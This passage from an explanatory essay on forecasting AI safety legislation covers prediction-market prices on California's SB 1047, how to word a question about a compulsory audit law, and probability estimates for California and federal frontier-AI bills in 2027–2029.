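These scores probably overstate how accurate the model would be in practice. Eidelman and colleagues tested it on randomly held-out tenths of their data, so it could learn from other bills in the same session, whereas a real forecaster has only past sessions. "Later events" include committee decisions, and a bill that a committee has just approved has few steps left before the floor. Reaching the floor also comes early in California's process, where a costly bill must then get past another suspense file and the governor.

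A committee's past approval rate may be a poor guide to a bill's chances. Yano and colleagues found that adding a bill's committee to their model made its predictions worse, even though the House Appropriations Committee recommended about half of its bills and the Ways and Means Committee only 7 percent. They suspected that such patterns don't carry over well from one Congress to the next. In California, a new chair could likewise make a committee's record out of date. The sponsor's party was a more dependable predictor. In every Congress they studied, the majority party's bills survived committee at about two to five times the rate of the minority's.

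Language models may help by reading bills, analyses and letters in full. *LegiGPT* (Yun and Lee, 2025) used one to study transport bills in South Korea's National Assembly and found that the mix of conservative and progressive sponsors, and the size of their districts, influenced outcomes. The study helps explain past bills, but it didn't test forecasts of future AI bills. Testing a language model on old bills is risky because it may have read news reports of their outcomes, so a fair test would record its forecasts before suspense day.

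### What did prediction markets know about SB 1047?

A prediction market lets people bet on an event, and its price serves as a forecast. On September 20, 2024, after SB 1047 had passed both houses, traders on Manifold, a site that mainly uses play money, gave these chances in *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?*:

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Newsom signs the bill | 17% |
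| Newsom vetoes the bill | 77% |
| The bill becomes law unsigned | 6% |

The first and third prices implied a 23 percent chance that the bill would become law. A related market on the site implied 26 percent, and the site's copy of a question from the forecasting site Metaculus implied 23 percent. Newsom vetoed the bill nine days later.

Traders were much more accurate on SB 1047 than the base rate. Newsom signed about 84 percent of bills that year, and a forecast of 84 percent would have had a Brier score of 0.71, compared with 0.05 for the market. Traders probably did better mainly because Newsom had publicly expressed doubts about the bill, which supports giving a governor's signals more weight than any other adjustment.

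One price on one bill can't show that markets are generally reliable, and by late September the hardest stages to observe were over. Prices from the days before and after the August suspense hearing would be a better test. If a bill trades at 40 percent before the hearing and has a 73 percent chance of release, its price after release should be 0.40 ÷ 0.73, or about 55 percent. A jump to 80 percent would mean that traders had either put the chance of release at only 50 percent or overreacted to the release.

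The same comparison would be useful for SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A forecaster who had learned only from SB 1047 might have been too pessimistic about them. But all three are among the country's best-known AI bills. Forecasts would add the most for obscure bills like SB 1106, on agentic AI, and markets for those bills are the least likely to attract traders.

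Betting markets could reveal suspense decisions early, since a few people know the results before the public hearing, but rules increasingly forbid those people to trade. A March 2026 report carried by ArcaMax described Newsom's move against officials who bet on inside information. The betting site Polymarket had tightened its rules that week, and its competitor Kalshi said it already banned insiders. These rules make betting fairer, but prices will reflect less of what insiders know.

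### Wording the question

A forecast is hard to score if people disagree about what happened. Another SB 1047 market, *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, avoided some of these problems by excluding similar but separate bills and extending the deadline if the session ran late. But it counted any "substantively similar" version of SB 1047 unless legislators had "gutted [it] so much that it now essentially does nothing". A version without outside audits or a shutdown switch might therefore have counted, even though many supporters would have called it a defeat.

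It is clearer to ask about a duty than about a bill number. For example: "Between January 1 and October 31, 2027, will a bill become California law that requires at least one private developer of frontier models to undergo a safety audit by an outside party?" A few rules would settle the likely disputes:

- Any bill counts, including a budget bill or one from a special session. This covers cases where legislators move the text into another bill.
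- The audit has to be compulsory. A registry of auditors whom companies are free to ignore, like the one in AB 1405, doesn't count.
- An executive order doesn't count, even if it tells agencies to prepare for audits.
- The bill counts on the day it becomes law, whether or not the duty has started. A later delay, repeal or court order doesn't change the answer.

The rule on executive orders matters right away because, according to Wolffe, Newsom's planned order on AI laws that have not yet passed was due in the second week of December 2026. If a question asks whether California will "adopt new AI safety rules" by the end of the year, forecasters could disagree about whether that order counts.

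Forecasters need a separate question for delays in when a law takes effect. For Colorado's 2024 AI act, the answer to "Will it become law in 2024?" would be yes, but the answer to "Will companies have to comply by July 2026?" would be no. If legislators may weaken a bill, it is also better to estimate separately the chance that any version passes and the chance that, if one does, it still contains the main duty. A forecaster who puts these at 60 and 50 percent gives the bill a 30 percent chance of passing with its main duty intact.

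### A California AI bill in 2027

The audit question above is relevant to 2027. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) adds that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to Wolffe, Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on pacing AI development, and Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 833, has proposed safety standards and compulsory evaluations.

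A single costly bill starts with a 34 percent chance of approval over a full two-year session. Newsom's approvals in 2025 equaled 33 percent of the bills introduced that year, compared with 44 percent over the full session. Reducing the 34 percent in the same proportion gives a starting rate of about 25 percent for October 2027.

Having several bills raises the chance that at least one passes. If four bills each had a 25 percent chance and their outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one becoming law would be 68 percent. But the outcomes would be closely linked, since the same chairs and governor would decide on all of the bills, and some bills may not require audits. The starting rate for the question is therefore between 25 and 68 percent, and 40 percent is a reasonable middle estimate.

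The new governor is the main reason to raise the estimate. Xavier Becerra called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly on independent verification. LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) shows that he was more cautious two months earlier, during the campaign. The later statement deserves more weight because it is more specific and he made it after winning, but it doesn't commit him to any bill. He also has no veto record as governor, so the 90 percent signature rate comes from Newsom's record.

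Forecasters also have reasons for caution. More businesses have a reason to object, because the proposed baseline standards cover all AI companies, while SB 1047 covered only the largest developers. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (Walters, 2026) also points out that politicians who want tougher rules depend on the proceeds of AI stocks to support the state budget. Fear of losing that revenue could make a committee chair or governor more cautious, even if the bill costs little.

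The chance of a compulsory audit law by the end of October 2027 seems to be about 55 percent. That estimate and the changes below are judgments.

| New evidence | Revised forecast |
|---|---|
| Becerra calls a special session on AI safety | 70% |
| Becerra publicly backs a specific bill with compulsory audits | 70% |
| The leading bill makes its audits voluntary | 25% |
| Appropriations holds the leading bill in May, with other audit bills still alive | 35% |
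| A policy committee passes the leading bill unanimously | 56% |

A special session would help by focusing legislators on a short list of bills, and Wolffe reports that it would let laws passed there take effect immediately. The new legislature takes office on December 7, 2026, before Becerra does, so the names of the appropriations chairs may be the first useful evidence.

### Federal legislation like Amodei's outline

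In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines a federal law on frontier AI. He proposed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits" on using AI to build stronger AI, and government control over the pace of development. The speed limit might require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared the regulation he wanted to the rules for cars, airplanes and drugs.

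Forecasters could ask whether any of the five will become a binding federal duty on frontier developers by January 3, 2029, when the next Congress ends. The starting rate for a single bill is about 4 percent. Nay's data give 3.6 percent. Thomas and Grofman report in *Determinants of legislative success* that 10 percent of the 9,551 public bills in the 1981–82 Congress got through committee and 37 percent of those became law, or 3.7 percent overall. AI bills have done slightly worse. Three of 150 passed, and none of those three was about safety.

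The rate for the whole question should be higher, because many bills could contain one of these elements and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill to address the public's worries about AI. But they will need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster or override a veto. President Trump's administration prefers light regulation, and Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects any bill to face a possible veto. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's plan has also had a cool reception outside Anthropic.

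For a separate AI bill, a judged chain might give a 60 percent chance of passing the House, then 25 percent in the Senate, then 40 percent for a signature or an override:

0.60 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.06

The last figure is fairly high because a bill with 60 Senate votes would have support from both parties, which might make it harder for Trump to reject. The legislation could also pass as part of a must-pass bill, or in a deal that gives Republicans preemption in exchange for audits. Together, these routes bring the forecast to about 10 percent. The chance that all five elements become law is much smaller, perhaps 1 percent.

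The five elements also differ in their chances of becoming law. Risk assessments are closest to what California and New York already require. Embedded evaluators have some support from the administration, since Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. Speed limits would restrict what companies can build, so they are probably the element Trump is least likely to sign.

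Republican cosponsors in the Senate would be the best early sign, and several could justify doubling the forecast. A White House draft with a binding duty, or audit language in both chambers' versions of the defense bill, could also justify doubling it. A party-line vote in the House should have much less effect. It would remove the 0.60 factor from the chain of probabilities and raise the chance of a separate bill from 6 to 10 percent. The bill would still have to get past the Senate and the president.
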